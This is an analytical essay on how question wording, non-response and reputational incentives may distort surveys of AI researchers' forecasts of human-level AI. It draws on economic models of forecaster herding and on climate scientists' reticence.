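Grace replied to these and other criticisms in October 2025. She wrote that funding for such work had been easy to find, which left little incentive to please anyone. Much of the money went to respondents, and she thought it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on reducing non-response bias and then feel obliged to funders to create that bias. In 2022 she had also tried invitations with different logos and affiliations and saw no systematic effect on response rates, though she says this was not a careful experiment.

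Her main argument is about who takes part. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so committed safety researchers can't have been a large part of the sample. Respondents who had thought about those impacts only a little or very little gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the same as the whole group. Different wordings of the question gave medians of 5% or 10%. This is good evidence that the 5% figure did not result from a high turnout of people worried about AI risk.

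Most of that defence doesn't apply to timelines. The invitation didn't mention risk, but it did mention "the future of AI progress", which is what the timeline questions are about. Someone who finds predictions of HLMI silly could have deleted the email on reading that phrase. People who had thought a lot about AI's impacts and people who had thought a little about them gave similar chances of catastrophe, but that doesn't show that the two groups expect HLMI at the same time.

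The low dropout rate does carry over, because it applies to the whole survey. Grace and colleagues also found that only 7.6% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, and this figure carries over to some extent. In the example where half of the respondents expect HLMI by 2047, removing these enthusiasts would lower the share only to about 46%, even if all of them were in that half. But this calculation accounts only for enthusiasts who might be over-represented, not for sceptics who never opened the survey.

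Grace says that a few people have avoided the survey because of their views. In 2024 she gave non-respondents a link to explain why they had declined. Only 12 of the tens of thousands used it, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research. She suggests a better test would be to pay some people much more than $50 and see how the answers change. If higher pay drew in reluctant researchers and the HLMI date stayed the same, there would be much less reason to worry about those who still did not respond.

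### A larger survey without forecasts

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for predictions at all. They argue that forecast surveys "mask the uncertainty and diversity that normally characterises scientific research", and that ESPAI treats its respondents as if they had special knowledge of the future.

This complaint is fair when people quote 2047 as if it were a shared view. It is less fair to the questionnaire, which lets researchers answer with three pairs of year and probability. A researcher torn between 2035 and 2090 can express her doubt much better that way than by agreeing or disagreeing with a statement. But if she has no real view, three precise-looking numbers may only hide that.

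In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people who had written AI-related preprints to take their own survey. They sent two reminders and paid nothing. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts all 7,595 people who started the survey. They analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of the invitations, which is the basis for the 4% that Grace quotes. Counting everyone who started would raise ESPAI's rate too, to about 18%, so ESPAI did considerably better on either measure.

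Grace also criticises O'Donovan and colleagues for excluding about 20% of completed surveys, for not being transparent about how they chose the population, and for reporting no effort to reduce or measure non-response bias. The first two criticisms look weaker now that, in their 2026 paper, they explain that they kept only completed surveys whose respondents had clicked "yes" on the consent form, and describe in detail how they built their list of authors. The criticism about non-response still stands. They acknowledge that people interested in such questions are unlikely to represent the field perfectly, but they don't estimate how much this matters.

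The survey's closest question to a timeline was whether AGI, which it left undefined, is inevitable. 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. A researcher could agree but not expect AGI until 2150, or disagree because a treaty might prevent it but still think it more likely than not to arrive by 2035.

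## How question wording moves the median

The effect of question wording is much easier to measure than the effect of nonresponse, since nobody knows what the researchers who ignored a survey would have answered, whereas surveyors choose the wording and often give different versions to different people at random. Grace explains that the people who receive any one ESPAI question are therefore an unbiased sample of everyone who took the survey. If two large random groups give very different dates for the same event, the difference in the question is almost certainly the cause.

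Psychologists use the term "framing effect" for a change in answers caused by wording that should not logically matter. Framing effects can help distinguish researchers who hide an estimate from those who never had a precise one.

### Every task and every occupation

The largest known wording effect in the timeline surveys is between ESPAI's two questions about machines doing all human work. Some respondents gave dates for HLMI, when machines outdo human workers at "every task". Others gave dates for FAOL, when machines could be built to outdo them in "any occupation". Grace and colleagues give these results for the three rounds:

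| Round | HLMI answers | 50% chance of HLMI | FAOL answers | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 259 | 2061 | 97 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 461 | 2060 | 202 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 1,714 | 2047 | 774 | 2116 | 69 years |

(The 2016 counts include some answers that were later found to be invalid.)

These dates are in the wrong order. Imagine a list of every task that people do, with the year $T_k$ in which machines first do task $k$ better and more cheaply. HLMI arrives in the latest year on the list. An occupation becomes automatable when machines can do the last of its tasks, and FAOL arrives with the last occupation. Every task in an occupation is already on the full list, so

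$$\max_{\text{occupations } o}\ \max_{k \in o} T_k \;\le\; \max_{k} T_k .$$

FAOL could come before HLMI if the hardest tasks aren't part of any job, but it shouldn't come after. Coordinating a job's tasks is itself a task, as when a hospital ward manager decides which duties can wait. The FAOL definition also refers to an occupation as "the task".

Each respondent received only one of the two questions, so the contradiction appears only between the groups. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the people who gave HLMI dates would presumably have given much later dates if they had received the FAOL question.

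One of several innocent explanations that Grace and colleagues listed in the January 2024 preprint of the 2023 results is that people picture physical work when they think about occupations but not when they think about tasks. The dates for individual jobs count against this. Before the FAOL question, respondents dated the automation of four occupations, including AI researcher, which is a desk job. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* breaks down the 2016 answers by where respondents took their first degree. Those who had studied in North America expected HLMI in 74 years but an automated AI researcher in about 124, while those who had studied in Asia expected them in 30 and 109 years. The date for AI researcher was also later than the HLMI date in 2023. AI Impacts also asked people to name an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated, and in 2023 the most common category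 was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, compared with 56 for healthcare practitioners and technicians.

Some respondents probably read FAOL as requiring employers to adopt the machines, despite ESPAI's instruction to consider only feasibility, but two results suggest that this doesn't fully explain the late FAOL dates. In 2016, respondents from each of the three main regions expected machines to be able to replace truck drivers within 10 to 13 years, which leaves little time for regulators to approve driverless trucks and for firms to buy them. AI laboratories would presumably be among the quickest employers to adopt an automated AI researcher, yet respondents gave that job one of the latest dates.

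The instruction to assume that science continues undisrupted came only with the HLMI question, so FAOL answers could be later because they allow for wars and other disasters. The 2023 figures give a rough check on this. The HLMI forecast rises from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, so it is at about 30% in 2037. The FAOL forecast for 2037 is 10%. If the only difference were a chance $d$ of a disruption that stops AI progress before then,

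$$(1-d)\times 30\% = 10\%,\qquad d \approx 67\%.$$

Respondents would have to think there was a two-in-three chance of such a disaster within 14 years. Some researchers may believe this, but it seems very unlikely to be the typical view.

The best-supported explanation is that thinking about particular jobs changes people's minds. Before respondents reached the FAOL question, they had estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers could be automated. They had also named one of the last jobs likely to be automated and estimated a date for it. Anyone who had just put that job 100 years away could hardly put the automation of all jobs 50 years away. People who received the HLMI question were not asked about particular jobs first.

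The same thing may happen, on a smaller scale, without any mention of occupations. In 2023, AI Impacts asked a random subset of about 250 respondents when AI would be able to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their answers gave a 50% chance within 27 years, three years later than the HLMI date. So respondents expected AI to take longer to do this one task than to do every task. The contradiction isn't perfect, because a machine could arguably outdo all human workers at mathematics without solving a problem that had defeated them. Still, a vivid example of a difficult task seems to make people more cautious than the phrase "every task" does.

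AI Impacts has always asked about individual jobs before FAOL, so its surveys can't separate the effect of those questions from the effect of the word "occupation". Asking some respondents about FAOL first could separate the two. If a few minutes' thought about surgeons and AI researchers can push a forecast back by decades, most people who answered the HLMI question had probably not thought it through in that way.

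ESPAI also provides a third way to estimate a date, without asking respondents to forecast one. They named the area of AI they had worked in longest, how long they had worked in it, and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. An answer of a fifth of the distance in five years implies that the whole distance takes 25 years at that pace. In 2023, the median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL.

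A researcher who worries about sounding alarmist has less reason to distort an answer about past progress in, say, speech recognition than a forecast. If many respondents had been hiding very early timelines, one might expect the indirect question to give a much earlier date than the direct one, but the difference was only five years. This is weak evidence, because the projections are for separate areas of research and there is no clear rule for how many areas must reach human level before machines can do everything. The projections also assume a constant pace, although most respondents reported that progress had sped up during their careers.

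### Naming the year or naming the probability

ESPAI's other large wording effect comes from whether the question specifies a probability or a year. A fixed-probabilities question gives a probability and asks for the year, as in "In how many years will there be a 50% chance of HLMI?" A fixed-years question gives the year and asks for the probability. Forecasting researchers have long used both kinds. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, call the general versions the probability format, where people give a probability, and the quantile format, where they give the quantity.

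Half of ESPAI's respondents give the number of years until the chance of HLMI reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half answer fixed-years questions, giving the chance that HLMI arrives within 10, 20 and 40 years. Both sets of answers are points on a probability curve, so a person with a definite forecast should describe the same curve either way. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* calls the two formats "logically equivalent" apart from the points they sample. But fixed-years questions have produced later dates in every round.

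In 2016, fixed-probabilities questions shortened timelines by about 29%, though the true effect could have been anywhere from 1% to 49%. *Forecasting AI Progress* found a larger effect in 2019, of 57%. In a model that included respondents' backgrounds and survey features, the question format was the only significant predictor of their dates. In 2016, where respondents had studied made more difference than the format.

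The 2023 result is the easiest to interpret because the groups were so large. The 875 people who answered in the fixed-probabilities format together gave HLMI an even chance within 17 years, or by 2040. The 837 who answered in the fixed-years format gave it an even chance within 34 years, or by 2057. (The effect may not have changed much over the years, since the 2016 and 2019 figures come from regressions on individual answers and the 2023 figures from averaged curves.)

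One person could give both answers. Ines, a made-up researcher, thinks HLMI will probably come in the next few decades. In the fixed-probabilities format, she answers 3 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 66 years for 90%, which fits the exponential curve $1-2^{-t/20}$. In the fixed-years format, she decides that HLMI is unlikely within 10 years, possible within 20 and about as likely as not within 40.

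| Years from now | Chance implied by her first answers | Chance she writes in the fixed-years format |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29% | 15% |
| 20 | 50% | 30% |
| 40 | 75% | 50% |

The hypothetical respondent's median is 20 years in one format and 40 in the other, the same doubling as in the real data. But she wouldn't feel that she had changed her mind. Her two probabilities for each date differ by 14 to 25 percentage points, and someone who only thinks "probably in the next few decades" can't tell which is right.

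It isn't certain why fixed years push the date later. Asking for the year by which HLMI is 90% likely may suggest that HLMI is almost bound to arrive, while asking for its probability within 10 years makes it easy to give a small number. Curve-fitting could also cause part of the effect, since it has to supply a median for anyone whose probabilities all stay below 50%.

Some respondents misunderstood the questions. In 2023, AI Impacts excluded answers from 206 of 2,752 people, about one in thirteen, because they gave lower probabilities for later years, which is impossible because a machine that exists within 20 years also exists within 40. Some answers added up to 100%, as if the person had been dividing the probability among three periods. AI Impacts removed these people's answers before calculating the gap between the formats, so they don't explain it, but others may have been confused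 in ways that are harder to spot.

Researchers don't know which question format gives more accurate forecasts, so AI Impacts weights the two equally. The familiar date of 2047 therefore combines the answers of two groups, one of which gave 2040 and the other 2057. That 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift in the headline date between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT.

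Question wording doesn't account for the change from 2022 to 2023, because AI Impacts used both formats in both years. Even the later of the two 2023 forecasts, 34 years away, was closer than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. The shift was also statistically significant among people who answered in the fixed-probabilities format. The surveys are much better at showing whether opinion has moved than at showing what year researchers have in mind.

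### Extinction as a percentage and as odds

The most extreme wording effect that people cite in arguments about AI forecasts concerns a probability rather than a date. In work published in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the percentage chance that humanity would go extinct by 2100, and the median answer was 5%. In a follow-up survey, the institute gave people from the same sample ten examples of events with known odds, such as 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails and 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning, then asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median was 1 in 15 million.

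*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* correctly cites a 750,000-fold difference between the median answers given as percentages and as odds, but doesn't mention that the respondents were members of the public. For extinction caused by AI, their median was 2% in the percentage version and 1 in 30 million in the odds version. The institute also questioned experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, but it gave the odds version only to the public.

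The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell which mattered more. One example was the chance that a random newborn becomes US president, which the institute put at 1 in 10 million. The median answer was close to that, so the examples may have strongly influenced the answers. But people who think in percentages may also treat 1% as the smallest respectable number, even for something they consider almost impossible.

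Question wording would probably move AI researchers' answers less than other people's. Grace and colleagues suggest that their respondents' expertise and quantitative training may partly protect them from such effects. They also found that researchers who had thought more about the social impacts of very capable AI gave higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes. If practice with small probabilities usually lowered people's estimates, these researchers should have given lower probabilities, though people who are already worried may also think about the subject more.

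A similar effect could still influence part of a timeline survey. Suppose half of the respondents consider HLMI within ten years absurd, but write 5% because 0.01% looks odd on a questionnaire. That would add about 2.5 points to the average probability for that year. It would affect ESPAI's early dates, such as the 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, much more than the year in which the average reaches 50%.

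### The LEAP scenarios for 2030

One of LEAP's early questions set off a dispute about wording in November 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute had described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. It asked what percentage of panelists would then choose each one "as best matching the general level of AI progress". On average, the experts answered 23% for rapid and 28% for slow.

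In *A major flaw*, Yarrow Bouchard objected that the slowest scenario was already fast. In it, AI could do about half of all freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. It could also plan and book a week's family holiday and write a three-minute song as good as a record label's, and in some homes a robot could load the dishwasher. Bouchard called this "either nearly AGI or AGI outright" and would have preferred a bottom option in which AI more or less stalled. Without one, panelists might take the slow scenario as the least that a sensible person could expect and adjust their other answers to it. AI agents have since improved so much that the programming part no longer looks ambitious, but the objection was to the choices panelists had in 2025.

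One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" covers slower outcomes too, since a world in which AI had stalled would still be closest to the slow scenario. He added that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true. A funder of the institute argued that the answers didn't suggest a strong effect, because if panelists had considered the slow scenario wildly optimistic, they would have expected many more of their colleagues to choose it.

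Bouchard answered that nobody can measure a wording effect from a single wording. If 95% had gone to the slow scenario, the institute's defenders could have said that panelists saw through the framing. Since only 28% did, they could say that panelists didn't mind it. This seems right to me as a point about evidence, and it applies to the critics too. The institute didn't give a random half of the panel a slower set of scenarios, so nobody knows whether the choice of scenarios moved the answers.

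The confusion between a scenario's chance and its share of the panel's votes is easier to demonstrate. titotal, another writer on the forum, showed how far apart the two can be. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She also thinks that 90% of the panel would recognise rapid progress if it happened, and that 20% would choose the rapid scenario even if it hadn't. The average vote share she should expect is

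$$0.23\times 90\% + 0.77\times 20\% \approx 36\%.$$

That is her best answer because the institute scores forecasts by squared error. If it scored them by absolute error, her best answer would be 20%, the share she considers most likely, even though her belief about AI would be the same.

The calculation also works in reverse. If she shares those views about the panel and answers 23%, the chance $p$ that she gives to rapid progress satisfies $0.9p+0.2(1-p)=0.23$, so $p$ is about 4%. If she trusted the panel completely, the same answer would imply that $p$ is 23%.

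Most panelists probably did no such arithmetic. The question was three and a half pages long, and nearly all of it described the scenarios. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, admitted that he had misread it as asking for the chance that a scenario would win the most votes. titotal suspects that many others also answered a different question from the one asked, so it is unclear what the 23% measures.

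The institute corrected its report by early December 2025 to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario, but it defended the question itself. The institute can score the forecasts by counting the panel's votes, even if people still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been. Ezra Karger of the institute added that the report's five main findings each rested on several pieces of evidence, and titotal accepted that the error didn't undermine the rest of the report. To fix the question, titotal suggested asking panelists directly how likely each scenario is and then, separately, how the panel will vote.

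Asking researchers to predict their colleagues' answers can make it easier to respond honestly, because they don't have to present the opinion as their own. But each prediction combines a researcher's private estimate of AI timelines with her view of the other respondents.

### Framing effects and private beliefs

Researchers' answers about HLMI differ depending on whether they are asked when it will arrive or how likely it is to arrive by a given year. Someone with a precise estimate would answer both questions consistently. The simplest explanation is that many researchers have no precise private estimate, only a rough sense that HLMI is decades away or coming fairly soon. For these people, the difference between 2040 and 2057 may be smaller than their own uncertainty.

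The surveys can't show how many respondents' answers depend on the wording. If the average doubles, everyone's answer could be somewhat flexible, or some people could have firm views while the rest are almost guessing. In 2016, 39% of respondents reported having thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, so considered views can't be very rare. It would help to compare the two question formats separately among people who have thought about the question a lot and people who haven't. If the gap disappeared in the first group, their answers would be much better evidence of private belief.

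Framing effects don't show that researchers are insincere. Suppose a researcher privately expects HLMI in 2035 but has decided to say 2045. She can answer 2045 when asked for a year, and give matching probabilities when asked how likely HLMI is by certain dates. If everyone misreported this way, the two question formats would produce the same median.

Framing effects can't rule out that researchers shade their answers. If researchers in both groups added ten years to seem cautious, comparing the formats would not reveal it, and both medians, 2040 and 2057, would be later than the researchers privately believe.

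Respondents may also shade their answers more under some wordings than others. Giving an early date for the automation of every job sounds like predicting mass unemployment, and a cautious person might find that more embarrassing than giving the same date for "every task". The fixed-years format also lets people look moderate by writing a low probability, without naming a year. To test this, a surveyor could vary both the wording and the promise of secrecy. If the gap between wordings shrank when respondents were promised more secrecy, part of it would come from concern about reputation.

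Question wording alone can create a gap between what researchers say in private and what they answer in surveys, so a gap suggests shading only if it is larger than wording could produce. Suppose a friend asks a researcher when she thinks the odds will reach fifty-fifty. That is a fixed-probabilities question, and the people who answered ESPAI 2023 in that format gave 2040. If she also says 2040, she will seem seven years bolder in private than her field is in the published survey, even if everyone has been honest. If the conversation is about jobs and the survey was about tasks, the difference could be far larger and in the other direction.

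An experiment that kept the wording fixed and varied only who could see the answers could detect much smaller effects. In the 2016 format comparison, an effect smaller than about 28% would have been hard to tell from chance. With as many respondents as in 2023, and similar disagreement among them, that threshold would fall to about 12%, or roughly three years on a 24-year timeline.

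## Why a forecaster might not report what they believe

Economists have asked for decades whether professional forecasters publish what they really expect. They have plenty of data, because banks and consultancies forecast growth and inflation every year, and those forecasts can soon be checked against the outcomes. Their theories explain why a forecaster might publish a forecast that is closer to the consensus than what they believe, or further from it.

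### Staying close to the crowd

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) gave an influential account of herding, in which people copy others and ignore their own information. It concerns managers who worry about their reputation in the labour market. Suppose one manager has invested in a new kind of factory, and a second manager's research suggests such factories will lose money. If she invests anyway and both factories fail, the two managers share the blame, but if she stays out and the first factory succeeds, she alone looks incompetent.

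As Moreno de Barreda (2011) explains in *Reputational Herding*, the key assumption of the model in *Herd Behavior and Investment* is that able managers see some of the same evidence, while less able ones see only unrelated noise. The same misleading evidence can therefore fool two able managers, so an observer thinks better of two people who make the same mistake than of someone who makes it alone. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on the paper, showed that managers in the model will usually herd even if able managers don't see the same evidence.

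Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, then applied the idea to forecasters. In their model, a forecaster can have a reason to shade even if nobody else is forecasting, because she is moving toward what everyone already expected. Let $\mu$ be that shared expectation, $s$ the value that her own evidence suggests, and $w$ the weight that her evidence deserves. Her honest forecast is

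$$h = ws + (1-w)\mu.$$

Suppose everyone expects some AI milestone in 30 years, her own evidence points to 10, and both are equally reliable, so that $w$ is one half. Her honest forecast is 20 years. An audience that takes her at her word can work backwards from 20 and infer that her evidence pointed to 10. When the milestone arrives, the audience will judge her ability by how close that 10 came to the truth. But she herself thinks 20 is the best guess, so she would rather people believed that her evidence had pointed to 20. She can achieve this by reporting 25, halfway between 20 and 30. In general she reports

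$$d = w^2 s + (1-w^2)\mu,$$

which gives her own evidence less weight than it deserves.

This works only if the audience trusts the forecaster. If people know she is tempted to distort her forecast, they will discount it, and Ottaviani and Sørensen show that forecasters then can't credibly convey their exact estimates, only rough categories such as "high" or "low". Their forecasts become vague but not predictably biased. A predictable bias can persist if the audience is somewhat naive, or if the forecaster cares about accuracy as well as reputation.

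### Standing out

Newspapers that survey economists often celebrate whoever came closest the year before. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models what happens when forecasters want that publicity. Suppose 100 economists agree that growth has a 50% chance of being 2%, a 30% chance of being 3% and a 20% chance of being 1%. If they all forecast 2% and are right, each gets a hundredth of the attention. The first to switch to 1% has a 20% chance of getting all of it. If publicity is all that matters, economists keep switching until 50 forecast 2%, 30 forecast 3% and 20 forecast 1%. An outsider would think they disagreed, even though they all believe the same thing. The average forecast would still match their shared expectation of 2.1%.

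Ottaviani and Sørensen found a similar effect in a contest between forecasters who each have their own evidence. The forecaster whose honest answer is 20 years would put about 62% of the weight on her own evidence instead of 50%, and report 17.6 years. This makes her slightly less likely to be right, but if she is right, she shares the prize with fewer people.

Laster and colleagues tested their theory on 1,197 year-ahead forecasts of US growth published in a newsletter between 1976 and 1995. They expected industrial corporations, which mainly use forecasts for internal planning, to stay near the consensus, and independent forecasters, who need publicity, to stray from it. The independents differed from the consensus by 0.82 percentage points on average, and the corporations by 0.37. This fits the theory, but the independents may also have used more unusual methods or genuinely held more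 unusual views. The type of employer explained only about 10% of the variation in how far forecasts were from the consensus.

### Preference falsification

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, wanted to explain why the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions surprised almost everyone, including their leaders. In his model, people gain or lose reputation according to the political preference they express, and they lose integrity if it differs from their private preference, which Kuran defines as the position they would take in a secret ballot. He calls this mismatch preference falsification. Since one person's stance hardly affects who governs, each person weighs only reputation against integrity. A government that most people privately hate can therefore seem popular until shortly before it falls.

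In 1978, the Ayatollah Khomeini was publicly declaring that Iran's monarchy was about to collapse, but that spring he told close associates that the Shah would survive. A movement's leader has an obvious reason to sound more confident than he is.

Kuran wrote about preferences, and a timeline is an expectation, but an embarrassing expectation can damage a reputation in much the same way. Suppose ten researchers all privately expect HLMI within ten years. Two of them will admit it once at least one colleague has, a third needs two colleagues to go first, a fourth needs three, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. Nobody speaks, because each is waiting for someone else. If one of the first two then decides to speak without waiting, the other follows, then the third, and soon all ten are publicly predicting HLMI within a decade, although nobody's private estimate has changed.

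### A simple model of shading

The following formula is only an illustration, not a result from any of these papers. Let $p$ be a researcher's private estimate in years from now, $c$ the answer she thinks is respectable, and $k$ the weight she puts on reputation relative to honesty. She reports

$$r = \frac{p + kc}{1+k}.$$

Suppose a forecaster dislikes straying far from either her belief $p$ or the respectable answer $c$. She reports the $r$ that minimises $(r-p)^2 + k(r-c)^2$, where $k$ is the weight she puts on staying close to the respectable answer. She reports her belief when $k=0$ and the midpoint between $p$ and $c$ when $k=1$.

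If a forecaster privately expects HLMI in 10 years, thinks 30 is the respectable answer, and has a $k$ of 0.5, she would report 16.7 years. If the respectable answer were 5 years because her colleagues expected HLMI by then, she would report 8.3. A forecaster who wants to stand out has a negative $k$. With $k=-0.2$ and a respectable answer of 30, she would report 5 years, half her private estimate.

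The table applies the formula to five researchers whose private estimates have a median of 15 years, again with a $k$ of 0.5.

| Private estimate (years) | Reported if 15 is respectable | Reported if 30 is respectable |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.3 | 13.3 |
| 10 | 11.7 | 16.7 |
| 15 | 15 | 20 |
| 30 | 25 | 30 |
| 60 | 45 | 50 |

In both cases the range of answers shrinks by a third, from 55 years to about 37. But when the respectable answer is the same as the true median of 15 years, the reported median stays at 15, as in the earlier example of researchers who all moved toward the middle. The median would stay there even if some people cared much more about reputation than others.

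When the respectable answer is 30, the median moves to 20. If $m$ is the true median and everyone has the same $k$ and $c$, the shift is

$$\frac{k(c-m)}{1+k},$$

which here is $0.5\times 15/1.5 = 5$ years. If researchers consider an answer respectable because they think it is what a typical colleague privately believes, the median can move only if they are wrong about their colleagues. That is why pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group misjudge what the others privately think, matters so much here. Shading can also help to cause it, since people who hear only each other's cautious answers will naturally conclude that their colleagues are cautious.

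Pressure to give a respectable answer could also come from outside the field. Researchers might know that their colleagues expect HLMI in 15 years, but worry that a grant committee would find any forecast under 30 years ridiculous. The median would then move by the same five years, even if no one had misjudged their colleagues.

ESPAI's headline dates are easier to distort than a median of individual answers, because they come from averaged probability curves. In the earlier example, Mara's median was 10 years, Jonas's was 100, and their averaged curve crossed 50% at 26. Suppose both shade their answers toward 26, with a $k$ of 0.5. Mara then reports about 15 years and Jonas about 75, and the averaged curve crosses 50% at about 31 years. This is five years later than before, even though both shaded toward the date their original curves gave.

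Publishing surveys might gradually correct pluralistic ignorance. In the table, researchers who thought 30 years was the respectable answer gave a median of 20. If they read that result and treat 20 as the respectable answer next time, the median will fall to 16.7, and then to 15.6 in the survey after that. Timelines would appear to be getting shorter even though nobody had changed their mind. However, researchers worried about a grant committee would have no reason to adjust their answers.

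### Named and anonymous economists

The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters publishes individual forecasts under code numbers instead of names. In a 1993 introduction to the survey, Dean Croushore wrote that anonymity lets economists take an extreme position they believe in "without feeling pressure to conform to the consensus forecast". He also reported the worry that some forecasters might be less careful if nobody could hold them accountable.

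Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2013), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, compared the anonymous survey with one that names its forecasters. The anonymous forecasts were more spread out. Anonymity may have freed people from pressure to conform, but Marinovic and colleagues thought the anonymous forecasters might instead be exaggerating more. The comparison can't show which explanation is right, because nobody knows how widely the forecasters' private estimates were spread.

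The anonymous survey also may not show what forecasters believe. People in the industry say forecasters often send it the numbers they have already prepared for publication. Preparing a second forecast takes effort, and forecasters may fear that the survey's editor would notice if the two differed.

Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, found signs that the survey's forecasters try to stand out, even though they are anonymous. They reasoned that a forecaster who wants to stand out should give too little weight to public information and too much to private information, while someone who simply overreacts to news should overreact to both. The forecasters underreacted to public information and overreacted to private information. Gemmi and Valchev found neither pattern in the Federal Reserve's internal forecasts, which it keeps private for five years.

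They used a model of these incentives to estimate that the forecasters' true beliefs were 20–80% less spread out than their answers. They also estimated that the incentives made the average forecast more precise than the average of the true beliefs, because forecasters who exaggerate their private information add more of it to the average, while their individual errors cancel. These estimates depend heavily on the model. The Federal Reserve's staff may also handle news better than other forecasters for reasons unrelated to publicity.

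Other researchers have found that forecasters tend to avoid the consensus. Pierdzioch, Ruelke and Stadtmann examined more than 20,000 forecasts of housing construction in Canada, Japan and the United States and found a bias away from the consensus and no herding. *Do forecasters really care about consensus?* also found a significant tendency to avoid it in an Israeli survey of firms' inflation forecasts, which controlled what participants were told about the consensus. So in economics, the evidence that forecasters avoid the consensus seems stronger than the evidence that they herd.

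Financial analysts provide a more direct test. *Anonymous Forecasts* compared analysts who switched to publishing anonymously with analysts who kept publishing under their names. After the switch, the anonymous analysts' forecasts became less optimistic and more accurate. The change was larger for analysts who were harder to identify in other ways, which makes it more likely that anonymity caused it. The study attributes the change to reduced pressure from brokerage firms to please the firms' clients.

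Marinovic and colleagues cite evidence that analysts with a record of optimism had more successful careers, even after allowing for accuracy. This is more worrying for a survey median than the results about economists who exaggerate to stand out. Those economists exaggerate in different directions and largely cancel each other out, but analysts whose employers all prefer good news would push the median the same way.

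### Caution among climate scientists

In climate science, forecasters have mostly worried about sounding alarmist. Hansen (2007), in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*, describes giving evidence in a lawsuit that car manufacturers brought against California's air regulator. Hansen, a climate scientist at NASA, believed the sea would probably rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. A lawyer for the manufacturers asked him to name a glaciologist who publicly agreed. He couldn't immediately think of one, although glaciologists had seemed deeply concerned in their conversations and emails with him.

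Hansen attributed their silence partly to what he called the "John Mercer effect". In 1978 the glaciologist John Mercer warned that global warming could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet. Hansen noticed that people treated the scientists who called Mercer alarmist as more authoritative, and he thought cautious scientists did better at getting research funding. After Hansen published a paper in 1981 on the likely effects of fossil fuels, the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his group and criticised the paper.

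Hansen also recalled a conference in the late 1980s, after he had told Congress that greenhouse warming had begun. Participants told a journalist that most of them would agree in a secret ballot that the warming was probably under way, and one complained that Hansen was saying things "that we are reluctant to say ourselves". This is close to the gap Kuran described, but nobody held the ballot. Hansen conceded that he couldn't see how to prove that scientists were holding back.

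In *When it's right to be reticent*, Ball (2007) replied that Hansen's colleagues had been right to hold back in the 1980s. Hansen turned out to be correct about the warming, but the evidence then was too weak to rule out natural variation, and he "could just as easily have been wrong". Ball thought scientists should feel free to share their intuitions as individuals, but not when they speak for science. Climate scientists also disagree about whether holding back or raising a false alarm is the worse mistake. *Reticence, Accuracy and Efficacy* (Oreskes and Lewandowsky, 2015) contrasts Hansen's concern that reticence delays action with others' concern that "crying wolf" would damage scientists' credibility.

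In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) found that scientists had underpredicted at least some important features of global warming, especially in the physical science reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Their cases included Arctic ozone loss and the West Antarctic ice sheet. They called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama" and suggested that scientific norms such as restraint, scepticism and moderation may be one cause.

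Their evidence is more about accuracy than candour. A forecast of sea level rise can be too low because the forecasters hid their fears or because they didn't understand ice sheets well. The IPCC's 2007 projection of 18–59 centimetres by the end of the century openly left out rapid changes in ice flow. Richard Alley, one of the report's lead authors, said he and his colleagues had resisted calls to estimate that part because they didn't know enough. A reader could easily have mistaken the range for a complete forecast, but that wouldn't mean the scientists had misreported their beliefs.

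### What carries over to AI researchers

An economist's growth forecast can be checked within about a year, but a researcher who expects HLMI in 2060 may have retired before anyone can check that prediction. Ottaviani and Sørensen's herding model and the contest models all assume that an audience compares forecasts with outcomes, so they apply only weakly to long timelines. How an answer sounds today probably matters more. Laster and colleagues mention a "Rolodex hypothesis", in which forecasters with extreme views get attention whether or not they prove right, because journalists know to call them for an extreme opinion. That could easily influence public statements about AGI, but it gives nobody a reason to exaggerate on a confidential questionnaire.

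Forecasters should also feel less pull toward a shared expectation when that expectation is weak. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, they have no temptation to shade their forecasts if people have no prior idea of the answer. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani tested a related model in a laboratory in *Looking into Crystal Balls*. Participants reported private information to others who judged how well informed they were, and the reports were more likely to be truthful when the outcome was more uncertain. AI researchers disagree enormously about when HLMI will arrive, so many of them may not know which answer would look respectable, or may disagree about that too.

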